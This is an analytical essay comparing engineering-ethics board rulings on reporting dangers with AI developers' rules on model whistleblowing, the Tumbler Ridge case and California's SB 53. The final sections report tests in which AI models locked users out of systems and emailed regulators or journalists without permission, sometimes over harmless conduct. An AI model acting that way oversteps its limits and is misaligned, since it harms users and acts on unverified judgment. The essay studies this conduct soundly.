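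A researcher could make the missing comparison. Miami-Dade has an online record of building inspection cases going back to 1996, and anyone can request the documents, according to *Building Recertification for Design Professionals* (Ascunce, 2023). The researcher could draw a few hundred reports at random, without knowing what became of the buildings, and record how each engineer described the urgency. Collapses are so rare that the sample might not include one, but it would show how often engineers write "in a timely fashion" about buildings that need emergency supports a year later, and how often they write it about buildings that are still standing safely after twenty years.

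## Whether the opinions add up to a rule

The Board denies that its opinions amount to a rule. In 03-3, the case of the house with the overloaded roof, it wrote that "no rule or set of rules can apply" without a careful evaluation of all the issues. But in the same opinion it called the tower case, 98-9, a "yardstick" and "a good measuring instrument." In 17-3, the case of the undersized beam, the Board wrote that the Code sets "a higher threshold of ethical conduct" than licensing law does. If there is a threshold, comparing the rulings should show roughly where it lies.

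### Eleven rulings compared

The Board rarely rates a danger on all four factors, so most entries in this table are inferences from the stated facts. Quotation marks show the Board's own words. The least demanding response comes first.

| Case | Imminence | Magnitude | Probability | Evidential confidence | Engineer's role | Response required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11-9, flood-prone house | "No imminent danger" | Property | Flooding in heavy rain | Judgment about the site | Dismissed by the owner | No report |
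| 21-10, frozen sprinklers | "Imminent" or only "potential" | One household | Needs a freeze, then a fire | A look at the pipes | Homeowner's wall designer | Write to the owner |
| 97-13, bridge wall | Not stated | Drivers | Not stated | "Speculation" | Pavement inspector | Tell the client and follow up |
| 13-9, sealed report | "Prospective" | Users of unidentified structures | "Speculative" | Study of one failure | Investigator bound to confidentiality | Ask the client, and go to authorities only if the threat is "imminent or urgent" |
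| 03-3, overloaded roof | Next snowstorm, but not "imminent" | One household | Failure "likely" in significant snow | Cursory inspection | Owner's inspector | Explain the danger to the owner's attorney |
| 07-3, weak roof design | Next winter | One building's occupants | Possibly "significant" | Plans showing half the required load | Warranty inspector | Let the manufacturer act, then go to officials |
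| 89-7, faulty wiring | Not stated | One building's tenants | "Could" cause injury | Client's admission | Seller's investigator | Report to the authorities |
| 17-3, undersized beam | Not imminent | Several households | Not stated | Calculation for one house | Insurer's investigator | Tell officials, homeowners and their association |
| 90-5, unsafe apartments | "Immediate" | One building's tenants | Not stated | Inspection | Expert for the owner's attorney | Tell the tenants and the authorities |
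| 98-9, flawed tower | Any storm in the next few months | Thousands | Wind "not unusual" | Own calculation | Designer | Tell the authorities unless the client does |
| 00-5, rotten bridge | Every heavy truck | Road users | Not stated | Inspection and consultant's report | Local government engineer | Alert several public bodies |

NSPE's Case 90-5, *Failure To Report Information Affecting Public Safety* (1990), is the clearest example of imminent danger, but even there the imminence depends on one person's opinion. The engineer "believes" that the defects are an immediate threat, and the Board started from that belief.

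The Board required the least of an engineer in Case 11-9. In NSPE's *Conflict of Interest*, Engineer B and a client disagree about where to build a house because of the flood risk. The client ends the contract, hires other professionals and builds the house. A later owner finds serious flooding after heavy rain and sues. The Board held that Engineer B had no duty to report the first owner's decision. The facts suggested property damage and economic harm but no imminent danger to health and safety, and other, presumably competent, professionals had taken over.

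This is hard to reconcile with II.1.a, which covers danger to "life or property" when somebody overrules the engineer. The Board did not list that section in 11-9, where the client had rejected Engineer B's advice, but listed it in 17-3, where nobody had overruled the engineer.

In 11-9, the Board also redescribed an older case. It distinguished the flooded house from 98-9 and 03-3 by writing that those two cases "clearly involved obvious and potentially imminent dangers." In deciding 03-3, however, the Board had seen no apparent threat from the roof, imminent or otherwise, and had given that as a reason for a slower response. Anyone trying to draw a rule from these opinions has to choose between the two descriptions of 03-3.

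### Reporting when any factor is extreme

One possible rule is that an engineer must go to an outside authority whenever any single factor is extreme. It fits 90-5, where the threat was immediate; 98-9, where thousands of people were in danger; and 00-5, where log trucks were crossing a failing bridge.

It doesn't fit 17-3, where the threat was not imminent and only several households were at risk. The engineer's calculation was strong evidence, at least for one house, but strong evidence isn't enough by itself. Otherwise, an engineer would have to call the city about a gutter that was certain to fall on an empty lawn.

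The rule also doesn't fit the two roofs threatened by snow, in 03-3 and 07-3. No factor is clearly extreme in 07-3, so under the rule the engineer would never have to report the roof, yet NSPE expected a report to officials if the manufacturer did nothing. For the roof in 03-3, the rule requires more than the Board did. That roof has the table's highest stated probability of collapse, but the Board did not require an immediate report.

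The rule also doesn't account for a duty that grows while nobody acts. Engineer A could reasonably wait for the manufacturer in September and still have a duty to call an official in November, even though the roof would be no weaker.

### Reporting when expected harm is high enough

Another possible rule is to report whenever expected harm exceeds a fixed level. The Board gives no probabilities, so we can test this rule only by asking what figures would make it fit the Board's opinions.

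In both 13-9 and 17-3, the engineer had studied one structure and feared that others had the same flaw, and the Board saw no imminent threat. Suppose that six houses have the flawed beam described in 17-3, three people live in each, each beam has a 2 percent chance of failing this year, and a failure kills one occupant in ten. The expected number of deaths this year is 6 × 3 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.036.

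Suppose the engineer in 13-9 has only a 1 in 10 chance of being right about the wider problem. Suppose also that, if the engineer is right, 100 structures have the flaw, each with 20 occupants and a 1 percent chance of failing each year, and that a failure again kills one occupant in ten. The expected number of deaths is then 0.1 × 100 × 20 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.2. That is more than five times the figure for the houses, yet the Board required a report to officials only about the houses. The figure for 13-9 would be lower than the one for the houses only if the engineer's chance of being right were below about 1 in 55.

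On similar assumptions, a roof with an even chance of falling on a household of three this winter would cause 0.15 deaths on average, about four times the figure for the beams. The engineer in 03-3 did not have to report such a roof immediately.

Different figures would reverse either comparison, so these examples do not refute the rule, but they show that one could easily make it fit by choosing the probabilities afterward.

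The house in 03-3 and the barn in 07-10 provide a better test. The expected harm is almost certainly greater for the house, because NSPE describes a danger to the barn only from "severe" snow, and people spend less time there. Yet the Board asked for a deadline only in the barn case. No fixed level of expected harm can explain both rulings. A rule that fits them must also depend on the engineer's role, since only the engineer in 03-3 had a client.

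### Always acting, with the danger setting how far

The rule that best fits the opinions is that an engineer must always act on a danger, and the four factors determine only how much the engineer must do. In 07-3, NSPE wrote that the need to address a public risk "can never be ignored or delayed unreasonably." All eleven rulings fit this rule if warning the person in control counts as acting. Even Engineer B in 11-9 had already argued with the client about the site.

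Case 24-01 is an exception, because the Board thought mentioning an early worry about runoff was merely prudent. Case 84-5, which NSPE summarizes in 07-3, raises a different problem. An engineer recommended a full-time representative on a construction site because carrying out the design could be dangerous. The client said this would cost too much, and the engineer went ahead without one. The Board found it unethical to continue, even though the engineer had acted by giving the advice.

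The larger weakness of "always act" is that it rules out almost nothing except silence. A useful rule would predict which step the Board will require, and the four factors can't do that alone. In 13-9, the engineer had signed a confidentiality agreement and could not name the structures at risk. In 17-3, the engineer had a calculation and knew where the houses were. He also had a client, but NSPE listed no confidentiality section among the rules it considered.

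The Board itself has found it hard to fit confidentiality into a rule. In its 89-7 opinion, reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, it acknowledged that three earlier opinions on II.1.c had never outlined the section's scope.

A more specific version of the rule might require an engineer to warn whoever controls a hazard to people. If that person won't correct it in time, and the evidence amounts to more than a suspicion, the engineer would also have to tell an official. Confidentiality could delay the report unless the danger is immediate, and a danger to more people would require warning more parties.

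This version fits ten of the eleven rulings, although in 03-3 the Board never said when the delay should end. The exception is 89-7, where the Board required the engineer to break a confidence without finding that the danger was immediate. But it's easy to fit a rule to cases one has already read. Suppose we rate each of the four factors, and the engineer's responsibility for the hazard, as high or low. That gives 2⁵, or 32, combinations, and eleven rulings can cover at most eleven of them. If a rule can answer either "report" or "don't report" for each of the other 21, at least 2²¹ rules, more than two million, would fit every ruling in the table.

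A fair test of the rule needs cases that nobody used to write it. The rule fails on Case 18-9, about a coastal development, where NSPE told the engineer to withdraw but did not require a report about the development itself. Many other cases are available. NSPE says its catalog has more than 600, though they cover 42 subject areas and many have nothing to do with hazards.

### De George's conditions

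Philosophers have tried to state the threshold directly. Richard De George, who worked on business ethics, proposed a widely discussed set of conditions in *Ethical Responsibilities of Engineers in Large Organizations* (1981). His main example was the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. He argued that employees may go public about a danger when three conditions hold:

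- the product will do serious and considerable harm to the public
- they have told their superiors about it
- their superiors have not dealt with it, and they have tried every other channel inside the company, up to the board of directors

Employees have a duty to go public only if they also have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer and good reason to think that disclosure will prevent the harm.

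The distinction between permission and duty helps explain 22-5, where a consultant had warned a water commission and the state about lead. The state had approved the new water source anyway, so speaking out again had a poor chance of success. Under De George's conditions, the consultant was permitted but not obliged to go public. The Board concluded much the same when it called further action a personal choice.

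The conditions fit Case 89-7 badly. The engineer knew about the defects only from the seller and so had little evidence to show an impartial observer, but the Board still found a duty to report.

Critics, including the philosopher Gene James, objected that De George required too much proof. The company usually holds the documents, and an employee who suspects a danger may have no way to get them. In the drum case, for instance, nobody could prove that the drums held hazardous waste until someone tested the samples. On this view, an employee with weak evidence of a serious danger should still look for better evidence or ask someone else to investigate.

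It seems fair to require strong evidence before saying that an engineer has a duty to call a newspaper, because going public can get the engineer fired and damage a company that has done nothing wrong. This argument is much weaker when the engineer reports to an official who can inspect the hazard before acting. Most of the reports that the Board requires go to such officials, so the Board can reasonably accept less proof than De George did.

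The requirement that disclosure be likely to work has a similar problem. When the county official in 19-10 failed to call back, NSPE required the engineer to write to someone else with authority. Under this requirement, the engineer might have concluded that the duty had ended because another call was unlikely to help. But one official's failure to respond doesn't show that every other official would ignore the warning too.

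### Davis's alternative

Michael Davis, another philosopher, argued in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that preventing harm is the wrong basis for the duty. Whistleblowers sometimes reveal wrongs that harm nobody, and they often speak too late to prevent anything. Davis's main example was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets. Boisjoly testified about the decision to launch only after the shuttle had broken apart in 1986 and the crew had died, but Davis still considered his testimony a model case of whistleblowing.

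Davis based the duty on complicity, meaning a person's own contribution to a wrong. Employees must reveal what they have learned through their work if they belong to the organization voluntarily, believe it is doing something seriously wrong, and believe their own work will contribute to the wrong unless they speak. Both beliefs must be justified and true. The duty applies even without a good chance of success or documents that would convince an outsider.

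Complicity explains a distinction the Board drew in 03-3. The Board called the designer of the tower in 98-9 "the creator of the circumstances" that could lead to a collapse, whereas Engineer C had merely inspected a roof. But complicity can't explain 17-3. The engineer in that case had not designed the undersized beams, and his work for the insurer did not prolong the danger to the other families. If complicity were the only basis for a duty, he could have filed his report and said nothing to the homeowners.

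| Case | A duty under De George's conditions? | A duty under Davis's? | The Board's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98-9, flawed tower | Yes | Yes, once the designer helps to keep the secret | Duty |
| 89-7, faulty wiring | Probably not, for lack of documents | Perhaps, if the engineer's report helps to sell the building | Duty |
| 17-3, undersized beam | Probably | No | Duty |
| 22-5, lead in the water | Probably not, since the state had already decided | No, since the consultant's work had ended | No further duty |

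Both philosophers wrote mainly about employees who expose their own organizations, so these answers extend their tests a little when the engineer is an outside consultant.

The requirement that the beliefs be true creates another difficulty. Suppose an engineer has good evidence that a boiler valve is unsafe, reports it, and later learns that the valve was fine. On Davis's account, the engineer never had a duty to report, because there was no wrong to contribute to. A defender can say that the engineer still acted reasonably, but engineers have to decide whether to report before anyone knows whether the valve is safe, so in practice justified belief has to be enough.

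A. David Kline replied to Davis in *On Complicity Theory* (2006), arguing that the supposed paradoxes came from misreading the older account and its main examples, including Challenger. He also argued that complicity cannot explain why governments and the public protect whistleblowers even when their disclosures cost companies money and jobs. Protecting the public from harm is a more natural explanation, and it is the one that fits Section I.1 of the Code. Complicity may still give an engineer another reason to speak, as when the tower's designer knows that the danger comes from his own mistake.

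### Teaching the opinions to a computer

Computer scientists have approached the opinions without first writing a rule. *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (McLaren, 2003) described SIROCCO, a program that retrieved Code sections and past cases relevant to a new engineering dilemma. McLaren started from the premise that nobody can define an abstract principle precisely enough to apply it to new facts by deduction. But experts link principles to particular facts whenever they explain a decision, and together those links define the principles by example. For instance, a list of rulings could show that "such other authority as may be appropriate" meant the state regulator in one case and the fire marshal in another, without anyone having to define the phrase.

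To use SIROCCO, a person first rewrote the facts of a case in a limited formal language, as a sequence of actions and events. The program then searched for earlier cases with similar sequences. It used the links between facts and principles in those cases to suggest which Code sections and precedents might matter in the new case.

McLaren tested whether the links helped by comparing SIROCCO with a version that lacked them. The full program predicted the relevant principles and cases better, and it also outperformed a program that searched the full text of the opinions. So the Board's explanations do contain reusable information about how its principles apply. But SIROCCO left the decision to the reader, and predicting that II.1.a is relevant does not settle whether to call the building department. The Board also used that section inconsistently in 11-9 and 17-3, which makes its citations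 an imperfect target for prediction.

Researchers have recently returned to the task with large language models. *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis* (Rauch, 2025) introduced ProEthica, a system that combines a language model with a structured vocabulary for engineering ethics and a search for precedents. Early tests on NSPE cases suggested that it could find relevant precedents and that it matched professional standards better than an unaided model, but the paper gives no scores. Rauch designed the system to assist human judgment, not replace it.

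Rauch and Weber (2026), in *ProEthica*, demonstrated the system on Case 24-2, about an engineer's use of AI. The language model extracted 134 components of nine kinds from the opinion, such as roles, obligations and actions, and a user checked and corrected them. The system then listed five things the engineer could have done but had not, and compared the case with 23 similar precedents. The text it worked from included the Board's analysis and conclusions, so we can't tell from this demonstration whether the system would have reached those conclusions from the facts alone.

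The clearest numerical result comes from Rauch and Weber (2027), in *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction*. Across 119 cases, methods based on the nine components found the precedents that the Board had cited at 3 to 8 times the rate of random selection, and did better than a method that compared sections of the text by overall similarity. For example, ten cases picked at random from the other 118 would include about 8 percent of the precedents that the Board cited in an opinion. At three to eight times that rate, a list of ten would include about 25 to 68 percent, which is useful to someone researching a case but would still miss many precedents.

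*A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation* (Rauch, 2026) reports a second kind of test, in which evaluators with engineering training found each of ProEthica's five ways of presenting an analysis helpful. Neither this test nor the retrieval test measures how often the system would agree with the Board's verdicts.

Other tests of language models use cases related to the Board's, but not the Board's own. *Are LLMs complicated ethical dilemma analyzers?* (2025) compared models' answers with expert opinions on 51 dilemmas in scientific research, such as disputes over authorship and informed consent. The researchers also collected 145 cases from the Online Ethics Center, whose subjects include engineering, but only as supplementary data.

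*TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) tested models on written codes instead of past rulings. It used 3,433 requests that conflicted with clauses of fifteen Russian professional codes, and eleven of the fourteen combinations of model and reasoning mode produced the conflicting text most of the time. The weaker models obeyed prohibitions twice as often as obligations, which is discouraging for a duty to report. But the test covers only clauses that a piece of text can violate, about one in five of those the researchers examined by hand, and an engineer usually violates a duty to report by saying nothing.

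### What agreement with the Board would show

A language model could agree with the Board on most of its cases without having found the Board's rule. In nine of the eleven rulings in the first table, the Board wanted the engineer to do more. The exceptions are 11-9 and 97-13, where it found no duty to report and no breach of the Code. A program that always answered "the engineer must do more" would therefore be right on 82 percent of these rulings without reading any of them. A model may also be repeating verdicts from published opinions in its training data.

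A program could succeed even on new opinions by matching precedents. Given a new case involving a bridge, it might find 00-5 and recommend alerting several public bodies. It would often be right, because bridges carry many people, but it would give the same answer for a footbridge in a private garden.

Small changes to a case could distinguish the two explanations. A researcher could move the inspection in 03-3 from June to December, or add a second family to the house, and see whether the recommended response becomes more urgent. Changing an irrelevant detail, such as the color of the shingles, should make no difference. Anichkov and colleagues similarly checked the language model that judged the answers in their test. When they replaced the relevant clause with one from another profession's code, the model no longer found a violation in 91 percent of the answers where it had previously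 found one. This is good evidence that it was applying the clause rather than its own standard of wrongdoing.

SIROCCO and ProEthica can find many of the precedents the Board considers relevant, but this is weaker evidence of a rule than passing such a check would be. A program that had learned a consistent rule would sometimes have to produce conclusions that differ from the Board's, because the Board has contradicted itself. It wrote in 03-3 that the roof in that case posed no apparent threat, and in 11-9 that the danger from the same roof was "obvious."

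## What AI systems are told to do about danger to others, and what they do

Even a language model that predicted all the Board's rulings would not be free to act on them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, publish guidelines for their models' behavior. Both companies tell their models not to report danger or wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. OpenAI employees can refer a user to the police instead, using their own threshold.

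### Two bans on unauthorized reporting

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which contains the rules for the models behind ChatGPT, allows a model to pursue only goals that follow from its instructions. It bars the model from acting "as an enforcer of laws or morality," and gives whistleblowing as an example. The rule has the highest level of authority, called "root," so neither users nor businesses that build products on the model can remove it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date the section containing this rule to September 2025 and list no change to it in the updates of December 2025 and August 2026.

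A business could presumably still instruct a model to send safety reports, since the model would then be following instructions. Suppose a building owner asks an AI agent, a model that can use tools such as email, to sort old inspection reports, and the agent finds that a column is failing. It can tell the owner. If its instructions also include copying urgent findings to the fire marshal, it can do that too. Without that instruction, it can't email the city, even if the owner ignores the warning.

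Several of OpenAI's other rules have a similar effect. Agents must stay within the scope of work agreed with the user and keep private content confidential when nobody has said what they may share. Models must also not reinterpret their rules because someone says thousands of people will die otherwise. This rule protects the public from users who invent emergencies to manipulate a model, but it also applies when the emergency is real.

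Two of the reasons that OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives for its rules as a whole bear on reporting. If OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions that seemed good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." A model also has little information beyond the current conversation, and it rarely has a full picture of the user's situation or of safeguards elsewhere. The agent reading the inspection reports, for example, may have no record that the owner braced the column last week.

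Anthropic reached nearly the same rule by a different argument. The constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 accepts that Claude could in principle report severe human misconduct to an outside party after exhausting its other options, but asks Claude to "basically rule out" unauthorized whistleblowing for now. Anthropic's reasons are that Claude's judgment is not yet good enough, that mistakes could do great harm, and that society has no arrangements for handling such reports from an AI. The company concedes that Claude may therefore fall short of what an exemplary professional would do.

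Claude has other ways to object. It can raise a concern in the conversation, propose an alternative, ask for more authority or decline to take part. It may also use a reporting channel set up for that kind of concern by someone with the authority to do so.

| | Engineer, under the Board's opinions | OpenAI's models | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning the person served | Usually a duty, even on a suspicion | Expected when danger is imminent | Expected, along with emergency information when life is at risk |
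| Telling an outsider without permission | Sometimes a duty | Banned | Ruled out for now |
| If the person served won't act | Report, withdraw or keep persuading | Respect the decision, but refuse tasks that break a hard rule | Object or decline to take part |

Anthropic presents the ban as temporary, and a model with much better judgment would weaken the company's case for it. OpenAI's concern about who should decide what is good for society would remain even if the model were usually right.

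### When a model should warn the user

OpenAI wants its models to try to prevent imminent physical harm, and its examples of a model watching live video come close to setting a danger threshold. If a user is working under scaffolding that looks likely to fail, the model should say so at once. If a user walks away from a pan on a lit stove, the model should say nothing, because OpenAI considers a warning at that point premature. Once dark smoke rises from the pan, the model should warn the user.

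The Board has usually set a lower threshold for telling a client. In the frozen-sprinkler case, the engineer had to write to the homeowner. But that meant sending one letter, whereas people would soon ignore a model that commented on every unattended pan. Waiting also does little harm in OpenAI's example, because smoke usually gives enough notice to turn off a stove. Waiting would be dangerous with carbon monoxide, which gives no visible sign, so a model that knows a heater is leaking should speak up before anyone feels ill.

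In another example, a stranger is lingering outside a user's home at night. The model should advise the user to call emergency services. OpenAI counts it as overstepping if the model announces that it is contacting the police itself. This rule makes sense when the user is able to call.

It is less clear what should happen if the user can't. Suppose a user reports a strong smell of gas to an agent that can make phone calls, then stops replying. The duty to try to prevent imminent harm and the duty to stay within an agreed scope are both root rules, and OpenAI tells its models to "default to inaction" when root rules conflict. On a strict reading, the agent would not call anyone. An engineer in the same position would surely call the fire department.

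Anthropic's constitution requires Claude to point users to emergency services or basic safety information when life is at risk, regardless of instructions from the business deploying it. This protects users even when the business has told Claude to discuss only cooking, but it helps a third person only if the user passes the warning on.

### When company employees call the police

OpenAI bans whistleblowing by its models but describes a separate process run by people. Automated systems flag possible violations of its usage policies. Employees review these cases and may refer one to the police if it involves "an imminent threat of serious physical harm" or another severe risk to public safety.

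US law gives companies a reason to choose such wording. A federal statute on stored communications lets a provider give messages to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The statute does not require providers to disclose, and most of the case law concerns email and phone records, not chatbots.

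*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by the law firm Edelson, quotes a slightly different version of OpenAI's threshold, "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others." This loosely fixes two of the four factors, since the harm must be both close in time and serious, though one possible victim is enough. "Credible" seems to combine probability and evidential confidence. In 13-9, the Board similarly required an "imminent or urgent threat" before an engineer could break a confidentiality agreement.

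### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. DW reported that she then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before taking her own life. Canadian police said about 25 people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

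OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Its automated system had detected the account, and employees had then reviewed it to decide whether to tell the police. ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, says the conversations described violent scenarios. Edelson, also citing the Journal, adds that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

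CP24 reported in *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) that OpenAI acknowledged its staff had considered a referral and concluded that the interactions did not warrant one. The Vancouver Sun reported in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) that police confirmed OpenAI had contacted them after the shooting. The Journal's reporting is the source for the number of employees and their disagreement.

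Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26. O'Leary (2026) wrote that employees had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold. "Planning" is narrower than "risk," because a person can pose a serious risk without having planned anything, or without typing the plan into a chatbot. An engineer who applied the same test to a roof would not report it until there were signs that it was about to collapse.

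O'Leary's description of the new criteria suggests that reviewers had been looking for something close to a plan. OpenAI had made the criteria "more flexible" because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack even when violence may be imminent. She wrote that the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025 under the new criteria.

The danger still has to be imminent and credible, so the change mainly affects how much evidence employees need. The Board likewise accepted an untested suspicion in the drums case, but Engineer B only had to tell the client, whereas OpenAI's employees have to decide whether to send armed officers to somebody's home.

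OpenAI had started work on the new criteria with outside experts "several months" before O'Leary's letter, so probably before the shooting. If a company lowers its threshold in the fall, an account that it banned in June may meet the new one, but nobody will notice unless an employee looks again. O'Leary did not mention any review of closed cases. This precaution would take little work, because the company has already found these accounts and needs only to reread the difficult ones.

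### What a ban can't do

The ban did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT. After police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, and it gave that account to the police. Like an engineer's withdrawal from a project, a ban may not stop the danger, because the user can sign up again.

O'Leary promised better detection of people who return after a ban, periodic checks of the thresholds in the automated systems, and a direct contact with Canadian police. The direct contact may matter more than it sounds, because building officials in several of the Board's cases ignored a warning or never received it, and a police force may do the same with an email from a foreign company.

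OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient," DW reported.

OpenAI now publishes a figure for its referrals, which may have increased. It made over 200 in the third quarter of 2026, according to a company post described in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). At that rate it would make about 800 a year, or one for every 625,000 users if ChatGPT had 500 million. The post gave no breakdown, so the figure doesn't show how many of the people referred were dangerous or what the police did.

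In the same post, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. It would also respond more cautiously when recent chats showed warning signs of violence. The company was working on ways for ChatGPT to end conversations when a user seemed fixated on seriously harming someone. These measures limit what a user can get from the model but do not alert anyone else to the danger.

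### Whether a lower threshold is worth it

Hindsight is as much a problem here as with the 2018 report on the Surfside building. To judge the decision fairly, we would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI's employees reviewed in 2025 and how many of those users went on to hurt someone.

As a hypothetical example, suppose employees review 10,000 accounts a year that describe violence, and five of the users will attack someone within the year. Under a strict threshold, the employees refer 100 users to the police, two of whom are future attackers. Under a looser one, they refer 1,000, four of whom are future attackers. The extra 900 referrals therefore identify two more attackers and 898 people who would not have attacked anyone. If the police can stop half of the attacks they hear about, and each attack would kill four people, the looser threshold saves four more lives a year than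 the strict one.

Many people would accept 898 mistaken referrals to save four lives, especially if most of the referrals ended with a phone call. But some police visits could go badly, and users who have violent thoughts and want help might stop mentioning them. Better evidence would help more than moving the threshold. For instance, a clinician might be able to review the 1,000 cases and rule out half before anyone called the police. OpenAI attempts this by using mental health and behavioral experts on difficult cases.

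### The lawsuits

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026 over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Victims and their families have also sued, accusing the company of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter.

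On December 7, OpenAI asked federal courts to dismiss the suits. It argued that it had no legal duty to alert the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting. In 1976, California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. OpenAI argued that it has no such "special duty to warn." A psychotherapist knows the patient well, and the duty concerns a "readily identifiable" victim, whereas OpenAI's employees were reading a stranger's messages.

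OpenAI can deny that it has a legal duty to report without contradicting its current policy, under which it would report the account today. The Board similarly asks more of engineers than licensing law requires. But if the company wins on this point, its reporting threshold will remain voluntary, and it could raise that threshold again without breaching any duty to the people at risk.

In the motion, OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The company offered these totals as evidence that the model behaved well, which may be true. They might also have been a warning sign that wasn't visible in any single conversation. As with the signs at Surfside, that depends on how rare such totals are. If one user in a thousand gets 1,800 refusals, the count means little, but if only a few dozen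 users do, employees should probably look at all of them.

### California's deadlines for AI incidents

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. It requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

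Miami-Dade's rule for building inspections also has two deadlines, but it covers a column that may fail, before anyone has been hurt. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require that harm has already occurred:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm
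- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

Only the last is a true warning. For the others, imminent danger mostly shortens a deadline that starts after someone has been hurt, which helps if more people are still at risk.

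California's SB 53 would not have covered the Tumbler Ridge account even if it had been in force in June 2025. It reserves "catastrophic" for risks such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident in which a model does one of a few specified things. Nor is a user describing violence to a chatbot one of the four kinds of incident that developers must report. The law sets a deadline for reporting a model that escapes control, but not for reporting a dangerous person.

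### Models that contacted outsiders

Before either company published its ban, testers had seen models report their users. In May 2025, Anthropic described the best-known episodes in its system card for Claude Opus 4, a document on the model's tests. The testers invented situations in which the model's users were doing something egregiously wrong, gave the model command-line access to a computer, and told it to "take initiative" or something similar. The model frequently took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or sending evidence to journalists and the police. In one example, it worked for a fictional drug company, found signs of falsified clinical trial data, and emailed US regulators.

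Anthropic gave no rate, saying only "frequently." It said earlier models had done the same thing less readily, and that the model took somewhat milder action when the instructions were subtler. The company thought such reporting might be appropriate in principle, but warned that it could go wrong if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information. It advised users to be careful with instructions that invite bold action.

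Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied the behavior more systematically in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* They staged varied, realistic misconduct scenarios and recorded when an agent reported the misconduct to someone outside the conversation, such as a regulator, without the user's instruction or knowledge. The reporting rate varied widely between model families. Prompting an agent to act morally raised the rate substantially. Giving the agent a more complex task lowered it. Providing more tools and a detailed workflow, which offered obvious alternatives to reporting, also lowered it.

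In October 2025, Anthropic's researchers released Petri, a tool in which one model tests another through long simulated conversations, and looked at how models respond to the severity of wrongdoing. Severity affected whether a model reported the wrongdoing, as did how much freedom the model had and whether the company's leaders were involved. But some models also tried to report plainly harmless conduct, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. The researchers suspected that the models were following a familiar story about corporate wrongdoing more than weighing the harm.

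| Change to the scenario | Effect on reports to outsiders | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take initiative | More drastic action | Claude Opus 4 system card |
| A prompt to act morally | Substantially more | Agrawal and colleagues |
| A more complex task | Fewer | Agrawal and colleagues |
| More tools and a set workflow | Fewer | Agrawal and colleagues |
| Conduct that is harmless but sounds suspicious | Some models still reported it | Petri |

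An engineer's threshold should depend on the danger and the evidence, but most of the rows in this table concern neither. A structural column is just as strong whether or not the agent is told to act boldly or has a long list of other tasks. The candy example is the most worrying, because an engineer who reported a bakery for using sugar would have failed to notice that there was no harm at all, rather than misjudged its probability.

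The scenarios also tend to supply strong evidence, such as memos in which managers discuss the fraud. In the Board's harder cases, the evidence is only a glimpse of a wall or a technician's hunch. A test closer to those cases would keep the possible harm the same and vary only the evidence, from a rumor to a signed laboratory report. A model with good judgment would ask the user about the rumor but object firmly if the evidence were the laboratory report.

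### What the tests can't show

These results come from models released in 2025 or earlier and can't be assumed to apply to those in use at the end of 2026. Developers have since published explicit bans, so current models probably contact outsiders less often, but a written rule doesn't guarantee this. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, because training can lag behind the text, teach the wrong thing by accident, or fail to cover unusual situations. When OpenAI tested its models against the document, it found broad improvement over time, but those tests cover many rules with only a small number of examples.

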